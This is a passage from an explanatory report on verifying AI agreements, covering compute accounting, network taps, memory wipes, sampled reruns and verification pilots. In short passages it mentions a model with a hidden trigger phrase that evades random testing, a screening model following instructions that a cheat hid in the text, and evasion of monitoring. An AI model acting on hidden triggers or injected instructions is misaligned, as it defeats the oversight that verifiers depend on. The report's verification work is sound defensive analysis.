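The parties still have to judge how well the filter works. It might miss a translation, or a textbook written by another model that was trained on the papers. The starting weights matter too, because a model trained from an older model's weights inherits what the older model learned. The claim is convincing only if the record goes back to random weights, or to a model whose training data the parties have already checked.

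*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists what a developer could commit to when it adapts an existing model, including which data are eligible, how much may come from each source and how the program picks its batches. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs rather than reruns to check these rules. It could be extended to count toxic examples, though someone would still have to define "toxic". *we need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outside evaluators inspect the data directly and review the developer's decisions during training, such as when it added a dataset and why.

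A computer can check some safety rules more fully than others. A rerun can confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, or that a filter examined each reply before it went out, but not that a model is safe to release. One popular proposal would require a company to convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would rely on unprincipled judgments.

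Rules about the purpose of research raise a similar problem. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) calls for companies to report how much compute they spend on AI research, safety research and serving customers, and for outside auditors to verify the reports. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a company slows down by cutting capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. The company would have a strong reason to label capabilities research as something else. A rerun would reproduce each experiment exactly under either label, so it couldn't show which label was right, which is why Dean and Larsen also propose where to draw the line between capabilities research and other research.

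AI reviewers could take over some of this judgment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its research includes a paper by Aaron Scher with more than 20 options for verifying limits on AI research. These include reviews of training code, and Scher highlights automated reviews that preserve privacy. If both sides committed to an AI reviewer's weights, instructions and seed, a rerun could settle any argument about what verdict it gave. They would have to agree beforehand that its verdicts were good enough, and a developer might still write code that misled it.

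### Whether a model performs as claimed

A score on a fixed test is easy to check by rerunning the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a developer would promise not to go below a certain value for the time being.

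If the model and the test text are committed, a rerun could settle the model's perplexity on that text. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers can game the measure. For instance, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse than it otherwise could, because it would give almost no probability to words like "size". Pachocki himself lists other problems, including that perplexity is difficult to compare between labs and doesn't reflect progress made after the first stage of training.

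A fixed test also needs known answers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends refereed delegation to cases in which answers are expensive to obtain. In its example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, but to check a prediction, a laboratory has to make the proteins and image them with an electron microscope. Two competing parties, at least one of them honest, help the researcher.

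In the simplest version, the researcher picks proteins at random and asks both parties for the true answers and for what each model predicted. The researcher accepts whatever they agree on. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher settles one disagreement with a single experiment and accepts all other answers from the party that was right. Without the parties' help, the researcher would need on the order of 10,000 experiments to measure error rates to within one percentage point.

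The simple version fails when both models are very accurate, because a random sample would contain hardly any errors. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the two parties supply random cases on which the models differ, and the researcher can check that the draw was fair. Cases on which the models agree do not matter, because both are right or both are wrong. To choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, the researcher needs on the order of 1 + 1/ε² such cases. For ε = 0.1 that is about a hundred cases, but the researcher still needs only one experiment. If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε.

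The helpers do most of the computation. In the worst case, the number of inputs they have to try grows exponentially with input length, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method with this kind of guarantee can avoid that growth. This probably rules the method out for language models, whose prompts can be thousands of tokens long, so the simple version looks more practical.

In an AI agreement, the method could test whether a new model complies with dangerous requests more often than the version that passed a safety test. It could also test a claim about one model, such as that it complies with fewer than 1% of these requests. The parties would have to agree in advance which requests to sample and what counts as complying. A model that misbehaved only when a request contained a secret phrase would pass, because a random request would almost never contain it. If a panel of experts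 took the place of the laboratory, its single verdict would have to be right, or the verifier would believe the wrong party about everything else.

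## Compute accounting: whether the declared work is all the work

If a state declares forty training runs and omits a forty-first, a challenger can reproduce all forty bit for bit and still learn nothing about the omitted run, because there is no record of it to rerun.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether a state's declarations are correct (everything in them is true) and complete (nothing is missing). Baker and colleagues started from this distinction when they designed their framework for AI. They test correctness by re-execution and completeness by compute accounting, in which the verifier works out how much computing a set of chips did and checks that the declared jobs make up nearly all of it.

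Some rules need only one of the two. If a company has to answer its customers with the model it advertises, correctness is enough, because it doesn't matter what else its chips do. If a treaty only caps the number of chips a state may own, inspectors have to find and count the chips, but nobody has to rerun any computation. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP needs both, because it covers every job on every chip. Accounting alone wouldn't enforce the ban, since a developer could cover a hidden run by declaring an invented job of the same size.

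### Counting the operations in a declared job

Once a developer has committed to a program, anyone allowed to read it can count its operations without running it. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions, so roughly 2mkn operations. The computational graph gives the size of every array, so a reader can count the operations for each operator and add them up to get the total for the job. If the prover and the challenger get different totals, the game can settle the dispute because it is only about addition.

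As a rule of thumb, a training run takes 6PT operations, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and T is the number of tokens. In the forward pass, the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight for each token. The backward pass adds four more, two to work out how the weights should change and two to carry the error back to the previous layer. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reported.

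The rule works for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, P has to be the number used. The rule also leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which make up more of the total as texts get longer. An agreement would do better to count operations from the graph.

Counting the operations the chips performed is harder than counting the operations the program needed. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP, which count each distinct operation once, from hardware FLOP, which include the repeats. In this case, a verifier who compared measured hardware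 FLOP with declared model FLOP would find a quarter of the work unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing.

A dishonest developer could also inflate its declared total, for instance by listing nearly the same job twice or by declaring calculations whose results are never used. Verifiers can search for duplicates. Baker and colleagues think unused calculations are the hardest to rule out, because a rerun would reproduce them, and a person or program has to read the code to see that they are useless.

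### A ledger for 100,000 chips

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about the rate Meta reported. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them 29 days. They provide 876 million chip-hours a year, which the state has to account for in its logs. The shares below are invented.

| Entry | Share of chip-hours | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP possible in that time |
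|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40% | 350 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Declared training runs | 30% | 263 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Experiments | 18% | 158 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Idle | 7% | 61 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 5% | 44 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 100% | 876 | 1.26 × 10^27 |

If the declared work explains 95% of the fleet's compute over a year, the other 5% is still enough for 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and well above what Meta's model took. It is equivalent to 5,000 chips working all year, or the whole fleet working for 18 days. This is an upper bound, since a developer could make little use of a few spare minutes scattered across thousands of machines.

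The precision an agreement needs depends on its compute limit and the size of the fleet. A run of 10^25 FLOP is 0.8% of what these chips can do in a year, so a verifier would have to account for more than 99.2% of the chip-hours to rule one out. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for more than 92%. With a million chips, the unexplained share would have to be below 0.08% for the lower limit and 0.8% for the higher one. An agreement should therefore state its tolerance in FLOP or chip-hours, because a fixed percentage allows more hidden work as the fleet grows. The accounting also has to cover more than one year, because a developer can save a checkpoint in December and resume training in January.

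Baker and colleagues add that a small violation at a known site and another at a hidden one could combine into a large one. They suggest a buffer, such as limiting each to half the overall limit, which would lower 0.8% to 0.4%. It is less clear how much a given amount of hidden work would help a cheat, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* leaves open what scale of covert computing would defeat a slowdown.

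Can anyone keep accounts to within 1%? The main obstacle is that chips seldom run at full speed. Baker and colleagues put their utilisation, the share of the theoretical maximum that they achieve, anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the programming. One of their methods converts declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

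A declared run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second needs 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 5.6 million at 50%. If the developer reports 6.9 million and the verifier believes that a good team would have reached 50%, a fifth of the reported hours are unexplained.

The verifier has to assume high utilisation, because otherwise a developer with better software than it admits would have hours left for undeclared work. An honest developer may have good reasons to run at lower utilisation, such as replying to customers faster. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help such a developer reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, though they recognise that this would mean handing over technology. Some noise would remain even then. They cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 run varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which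 is more than the 0.8% in the example.

The verifier can narrow the range by rerunning part of a job on identical chips and timing it, which shows how long the declared program takes. The timing doesn't show whether the developer ran a faster version with the same results and used the saved time for something else. On this evidence, accounts that rely only on declared operations and chip-hours could support a limit of 10^26 FLOP on a modest fleet, if the two sides agreed closely on utilisation, but not a limit of 10^25 FLOP on a large fleet.

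### Chips, hours and idle time

The number of chips in the ledger has to come from an inventory. Baker and colleagues mention a chip registry as one possible form. It could list each chip's owner and location and record when the chip is moved, breaks or is scrapped. If the inventory omits 5,000 chips, the accounts for the other 100,000 may still balance.

The accounting covers chips because high-end AI chips have few other uses and large clusters are hard to overlook. Datasets and algorithms are easier to hide because they fit on a disk, and electricity is easy to measure but has many uses besides AI. States may also find it easier to reveal where their chips are than what the chips are computing. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

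Chip-hours are the most familiar unit in compute accounting, since cloud companies bill by them. A verifier could check the operator's logs against electricity meters on each server's power supply, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Some chip-hours will go to non-AI work, such as physics simulations, and an operator could disguise a training run as one of these jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest moving the non-AI work to ordinary processors or developing separate checks for it.

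A dispute game cannot check a claim that a chip was idle, because an idle chip has no input or output. There is nothing to rerun and no claim of the form f(x) = y to dispute. Every data centre has some idle time, from spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that nobody has started using. In the ledger above, the idle hours could hide a larger run than the unexplained hours could. The evidence that a chip was idle therefore has to be physical. A meter can confirm that a chip was off, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found that the current a chip draws can be used to distinguish training from idling and inference.

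### Filling a computer's memory to show that it holds nothing else

A training run has to store its state between steps. One checkpoint of Meta's model takes 4.9 terabytes. If a verifier could regularly erase everything stored on a group of machines and control what went back in, a hidden run on them would lose its progress each time.

The operator controls the machines, so the verifier can't rely on their reports that they are empty. Instead, the operator fills all the memory with data the verifier has chosen, and the verifier asks for pieces from random locations. If the operator can produce every piece promptly, the memory must be full of the verifier's data and has no room for a checkpoint. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes how the firm Amodo Design tested it.

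A rack of AI chips can hold about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over a normal 400-gigabit link. Amodo therefore has the machines generate the data themselves from a short seed. The danger is that a cheat could keep only the seed and recompute each piece when the verifier asks for it. To prevent this, the value at each location n depends on values at other locations:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

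Here H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the locations on which n depends, and ‖ joins values end to end. An operator that has deleted L(n) has to compute a long chain of hashes to recover it, and the verifier allows only a millisecond. The processor that Amodo tested could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, but the chain required at least 65,536, so only an operator that had stored the value could answer in time.

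The method must compute many hashes that it does not store. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) with one large structure would take 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 61 hours. Amodo cut this time by dividing the memory into many small parts and filling them in parallel. It estimates from tests on Nvidia's H200 chips that wiping the working memory of one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

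Disks take much longer to wipe than working memory. The drive Amodo tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, taking an hour and 35 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could need more than 24 hours. Wiping only the working memory each day would take up about 3% of the chips' time, but wiping the disks too could leave no time for anything else. One solution would be to keep the disks separate from the chips, and Amodo plans to look at data centre designs that allow this.

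The operator also has to fill all the memory at once, or it could move a checkpoint from one machine to the next ahead of the wipe. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo does not yet know how to wipe it. On the machines, Amodo expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, far too little for the 810 gigabytes of weights in Meta's model. But if each tray kept that much, a thousand trays could together hold the weights.

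A wipe limits how long a hidden run can build on its own results, provided those results can't leave the building before the wipe and return afterwards. It doesn't reveal what the chips computed beforehand. For these reasons, samdorey treats wipes as one part of a system that also includes reruns and network taps.

### Sites that nobody declared

All these measures apply only to chips the verifier knows about. Even a perfect ledger for every declared data centre would not cover an undeclared one, where 5,000 chips could perform 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

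Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route most likely to escape detection, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch a hidden run at a known site 95% of the time but find a secret site only 20% of the time, the cheat would use a secret site and face a 20% chance of being caught. Beyond a certain point, money would do more good spent on tracing chips than on better reruns.

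The methods for finding secret sites are older than AI and include satellite pictures, espionage, whistleblowers and inspections to check that nobody has diverted chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that such methods can show the broad shape of another state's activities, including its investment in computing and power supply, but not the details of what it computes. They judge that rules on data centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

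Which data centres inspectors must account for depends on how small a useful site can be. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many places with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to account for small data centres as well as big ones. If training still needs thousands of chips in one place, inspectors can concentrate on buildings that are hard to hide.

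### Compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a version of compute accounting that companies could start on now, using audited reports called verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland gives the auditors two tasks. They verify that the computing they can see is divided as the company claims, which corresponds closely to correctness, and that the company does no computing out of their sight, which corresponds closely to completeness. He thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs an inventory as well as a record of use.

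Dean and Larsen worked out a four-step procedure that ends with an audit. First, the company logs every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also logs the code and datasets, and for inference jobs the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into later training. Second, it converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, estimates idle time, and uses AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs improve AI capabilities. Third, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. In the same report, it describes a random sample of the projects it classed as something other than capabilities work.

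In their example, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%, counting customer traffic that feeds into training.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They expect this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

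They also accept that their basic procedure would not hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would be under pressure to cheat. They argue that with additional measures auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then, though this is an estimate for a proposed system. Whether 6% is good enough depends on the purpose. If it means 6% of a company's total computing, it matters little for a cut as large as the one in their example, but a company that reported 15% could really be at 21%, two-fifths over the cap. For the state with 100,000 chips, 6% of a year's work is 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an error far too large for a treaty that limits single runs to 10^25 FLOP.

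Dean and Larsen note that the reports could still be wrong if executives lie, staff conspire without their leaders' knowledge, or a company does capabilities work on somebody else's computers. To discourage this, they want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial reports. That gives a company's board a reason to check the figures. The penalties would do much less to deter a government that was helping the company cheat, so the scheme fits domestic regulation better than a treaty between rivals.

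Privacy leaves another gap, because some customers pay for a service that keeps none of their data. For them, the company would log the number of tokens but no transcript, so nobody could rerun their conversations from the company's logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that these customers could keep their own records and produce them on request. They would exempt small customers, because a large fraud would then need help from an implausible number of them.

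Another objection is that limits on compute are the wrong tool. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather delay companies' internal use of their newest models, so that those models can't speed up the research. In reply, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland argues that an auditor checking compliance with a delay would also have to account for all of the company's computing, because the newest model could be running on any chip the auditor had missed.

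## Random challenges to recorded work

A verifier has to combine compute accounting with reruns, but rerunning every declared job would take a second fleet of the same size. In most recent proposals, devices in the data centre produce commitments to everything that goes in and out, and the verifier later reruns only the work behind a few randomly chosen commitments.

### From chip snapshots to network taps

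Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough records of each training run to explain any snapshot that an inspector retrieved. Scher and Thiergart cite Shavit for the idea of rerunning part of a data centre's declared work.

An inspector who relies on such snapshots has to trust the chip that makes them, which is hard to do if a rival state controls the supplier. Baker and colleagues include on-chip security features as one of their six layers, but add layers that use separate devices, some of which inspectors could fit to existing machines. One such device is the network tap, which copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable without altering it. Harack and colleagues similarly combine purpose-built verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre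 that both sides have vetted.

By 2026 the tap had become the main recording device. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar scheme, in which a device commits to encrypted traffic and the verifier periodically challenges a random output. The better a permitted computation predicts that output, the less room there is to smuggle results in it.

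Taps address the objection, raised in the first section, that a developer could commit to a false log from the start. The developer can still write a false log, but it has to match traffic that somebody else's device has fingerprinted. The technology is also familiar. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the boundary of an AI data centre would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost.

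### A customer's request, from cable to verdict

The most detailed description of the whole process is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in June 2026. It starts with a group of a few hundred chips whose only connection to the outside world is a tapped cable.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot running on these chips to summarise a contract. The request and the summary travel over the cable mixed with file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap hashes all of this traffic in groups of packets, regardless of where one request ends and the next begins. Its circuits are simple and nobody can reprogram them. It doesn't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide stolen data in their last digits.

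The hashes go to both the developer and the verifier, who each record the arrival time. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap sent nothing else. The developer also keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list that matches hashes to requests.

Weeks later, the verifier's random draw includes the hashes that cover the summary. The developer must supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed for an exact rerun, such as the model version and how many requests the chips processed together. This material goes into a sealed room in the developer's building, where computers belonging to each side, and preferably to a third party as well, check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the request and rerun the model. They also check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the agreement allowed this use.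 If none of the computers finds a problem, the verifier learns only that the challenged hashes passed.

The check can fail in three ways. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer fails outright. If the rerun produces a different summary, the developer may have given false details or run something else, but a technical fault is also possible. If the computers in the room produce different outputs, they release no result and somebody has to investigate.

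The verifier can challenge a record for as long as the developer keeps it. It can therefore check old traffic with newer detection software, and anyone cheating would have to guess what that software will look for. But storage could become expensive. In the overview's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its reply take up four kilobytes, the records grow by 68 terabytes a day, or about 25,000 terabytes a year. That is a tenth of what Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could hold. Cankaya's cost estimate allows for total traffic up to a hundred times the customer traffic. At that level, a year's records would fill ten such systems, unless the developer could regenerate the traffic on demand.

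### A training step

Training is harder to record. Suppose again that a developer secretly trains on papers about engineering viruses at step 437,512. The 16,384 chips constantly exchange adjustments to the weights, so the taps have to go on the cables into and out of the whole cluster. There they record the data that goes in and any checkpoints that go out to storage, but not what happens within a single step. The verifier can then only challenge a whole interval between two checkpoints, which in the earlier example meant rerunning 10,000 steps.

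The alternative is to put taps inside the cluster. In each training step, each parallel copy of the model produces 810 gigabytes of adjustments, as much as the weights. Cankaya thinks taps on the cluster's fast links would probably have to record traffic at random moments instead of all of it, and estimates that they would cost 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre.

If a tap happened to record part of step 437,512, the developer would have to produce the weights and the batch of data from that step. If it had not stored the weights, it could recreate them by rerunning training from the last checkpoint. The computers in the sealed room would then rerun the step and compare the adjustments with the tap's hash. On 256 chips like Meta's, this would take about six and a half minutes at the original run's efficiency.

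These checks on training are further from use than the checks on inference. Researchers at a May 2026 workshop discussed a working prototype for rerunning inference, but listed evidence about training as a direction for future research (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share p of the records is false, meaning that the chips did something other than what the developer declared. A record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p. If the verifier makes n independent draws, all of them are true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance d of drawing at least one false record is therefore

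d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Records checked | Chance of finding a 1% false share | Chance of finding a 0.1% false share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
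| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So a verifier who wants 95% confidence needs about 3/p checks.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in India than in Denmark. For the fleet with 17 billion requests a day, 3,000 checks cover one request in 5.7 million, but they still have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false.

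But 0.1% of that fleet's traffic is 17 million requests a day. If an agreement limits the number of violations rather than their share, the number of checks needed grows with the fleet. To have a 95% chance of detecting a million false records a day, the verifier would need about 51,000 checks, and twice as many for a fleet twice the size. That is still only one request in 330,000, so the compute needed for reruns is unlikely to stop anyone from checking inference this way.

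The chance of catching a hidden training run also depends on what the verifier draws. A developer could log the run as a single job among billions, and a verifier who drew jobs at random would almost never pick it. If each draw instead picks a random chip at a random moment, the chance of hitting the run depends on how much computing it used. In the ledger for 100,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP was 0.8% of what the fleet could do in a year. About 380 such draws over the year would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, or 3,800 draws for a million chips. That looks much easier than explaining 99.2% of the chip-hours with logs and meters. However, this method works only if the developer has put a false record in the run's place, not if the developer claims that the chips were idle.

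### Where the formula fails

Sampling is a poor way to enforce a rule that must never be broken. If one reply out of 17 billion gives somebody the missing step for a biological weapon, 3,000 random checks have about one chance in 5.7 million of finding it. Even rerunning half of all requests would miss it half the time. The verifier could improve the odds by using the manifest to focus on certain kinds of traffic, but the developer writes the manifest and would not label the reply honestly.

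The formula also assumes that the developer can neither predict nor influence the draw. The developer cannot predict a draw made after the commitment, but preventing it from influencing the result is harder because it holds the data. If the agreement let it lose 1% of its records without penalty, it could put every false record in that 1% and blame a broken disk. A missing record therefore has to count as a failed check, even though honest developers lose files too.

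Finally, a check may fail to recognise a false record. If it recognises one only with probability q, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. When 1% of records are false and q is 50%, 300 checks detect at least one false record with probability 78%, and the verifier needs 600 to get back to 95%. If no check can recognise a certain trick, q is zero for that trick and no number of checks will detect it. For example, a compromised machine could return the developer's claimed answer without doing the computation. The overview's design prevents this by giving the machine that does the rerun only the inputs and having a separate, simpler computer compare the result with the claim. No such fix exists for judgments about meaning. An AI model that screens conversations for forbidden uses might consistently miss a disguised request, or follow an instruction that the cheat has hidden in the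 text.

### Cheats who fear getting caught

Sampling leaves some cheating undetected, so it has to work by deterrence. Cryptographers model this with a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but only if it is unlikely to be caught. Most cryptographic protocols assume either that dishonest parties follow the rules or that they may break them in any way, and Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary as a model in between in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). A protocol for such an adversary has to catch it with some fixed probability, which *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) calls the deterrence factor. This protocol can be much more efficient than one that has to prevent all cheating.

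Cankaya applies this model to states. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, he sets the aim that cheating should have a negative expected return. With d as the chance of detection, this requires

d × penalty > (1 − d) × gain

If d is 1%, this gives the earlier factor of 99. If d is 95%, a penalty just above one-nineteenth of the gain is enough. Repeated audits also make detection more likely over time. A cheater with a 10% chance of being caught each day has a 96% chance of being caught within a month.

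This model may not fit a state that is prepared to leave the agreement. Cankaya assumes that even rival states will want to hide their cheating. That is plausible as long as the cheating state benefits from the others' restraint, since they can stop holding back once they find out. But a state that plans to leave next year has already decided to give up that benefit. Getting caught would then do little more than make it leave early, which may not be enough to deter it.

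Against such a state, verification mainly provides warning. Suppose it secretly diverts 1,000 of its 100,000 chips. Those chips would need 289 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the diversion made 1% of the fleet's records false, 300 checks a day would have a 95% chance of exposing it on the first day. The state could instead disconnect the taps and use the whole fleet. The other parties would notice at once, because the hashes would stop arriving, but the run would take only three days. A smaller fleet would lengthen that warning, but more checks would not.

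### When a sampled rerun doesn't match

The sampling formula also applies to honest mistakes. If one true record in 10,000 fails its check because of a faulty chip or a lost file, a verifier who makes 3,000 checks a day has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. Treating every false alarm as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement, but if the verifier dismissed them all as malfunctions, a cheat could use the same excuse. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of what ambiguous technical evidence can lead to. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on escalating steps of disclosure and investigation, but doesn't specify what the investigation would involve.

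A dispute game could be one of those steps. It would not help with missing traffic, because there would be nothing to dispute. But when the rerun of the contract summary produces a different text, the verifier can ask the developer for a full list of intermediate results, from the recorded request to the recorded reply. If the developer cannot produce one, its record was wrong. Otherwise, the halving procedure can find where the developer's list diverges from the verifier's. A model with 100 layers and 15 operators per layer runs 1,500 operators for each token, or 750,000 for a reply of 500 tokens, so 20 questions are enough to find the first disputed operator.

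Knowing that operator narrows down the cause. One side's machine may have multiplied two matrices incorrectly, or the two sides may have added the same numbers in different orders because the developer logged the wrong number of simultaneous requests. One such error is weak evidence of cheating, but fifty that all hide the same unapproved model would be much stronger evidence.

The game also gives the accuser evidence to show others. In the basic covert model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi extended the model in *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012) so that the honest party receives a certificate that convinces outsiders, and a dishonest party cannot forge one to frame somebody innocent. They argue that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences deters cheating much more than detection alone, so even a small chance of getting caught would be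 enough. A single disputed multiplication could serve a similar purpose between states because any neutral laboratory could repeat it, but unlike the certificate, it might reveal some of the developer's data.

### The pilots

Two companies are trying to build parts of such a system. One is Amodo, the engineering firm behind the memory-wiping tests. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with DiFR, a method that checks replies by rerunning them and tolerates small numerical differences. In August 2026, Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton, reported in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the company was still building its inference pilot in Sheffield. He suggested that the UK's AI Security Institute try to disguise training as inference to test whether the system would detect it.

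The other pilot focuses more on testing the system against attacks. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is installing its equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute runs an independent red team, a group that tries to break the system, and Lucid cannot review the test plan in advance. The results will be public even if the system fails.

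Lucid's first setup tests claims about where the chips are, which jobs they ran and which model they loaded. It uses security features on the chips, power readings and commitments to statistics about the traffic, but doesn't keep the traffic itself, so nobody could later challenge a random reply and rerun it. Lucid plans separate prototypes for reruns. It also aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10%, which would help spot large discrepancies, but the limit of 10^25 FLOP in the example required accuracy to within 0.8%. Lucid acknowledges that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

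Neither company has published results from its pilot. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for reruns had advanced significantly, but that secure rerun servers, proper installation of taps and physical security were all behind schedule. Attack tests on reruns had not started. Amodo's head estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on this full-time and that total spending on the technology for international agreements has been under £15 million, though he says that his company would benefit from more spending.

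## Whether honest reruns give the same result

Audits and dispute games compare hashes, which match only if the underlying results agree in every bit. Two honest parties who run the same program on the same data often get different hashes because computers round numbers during calculations.

### Why the order of addition matters

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the sum, because the chip stores numbers with a fixed number of digits and a movable point. A calculator that keeps three significant digits behaves similarly. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

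As an example, Srivastava and colleagues add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. In the 32-bit format FP32, the sums differ by only about two millionths. But rounding them to a 16-bit format gives 23.390625 for one and 23.375 for the other, because they happen to lie at the boundary between rounding up and rounding down.

In a large matrix multiplication, each output number is a sum of thousands of products, which a chip splits among many small processors. Different types of chip have different numbers of these processors, so the software splits the sums differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of chip gave the same result, but each type produced a different model.

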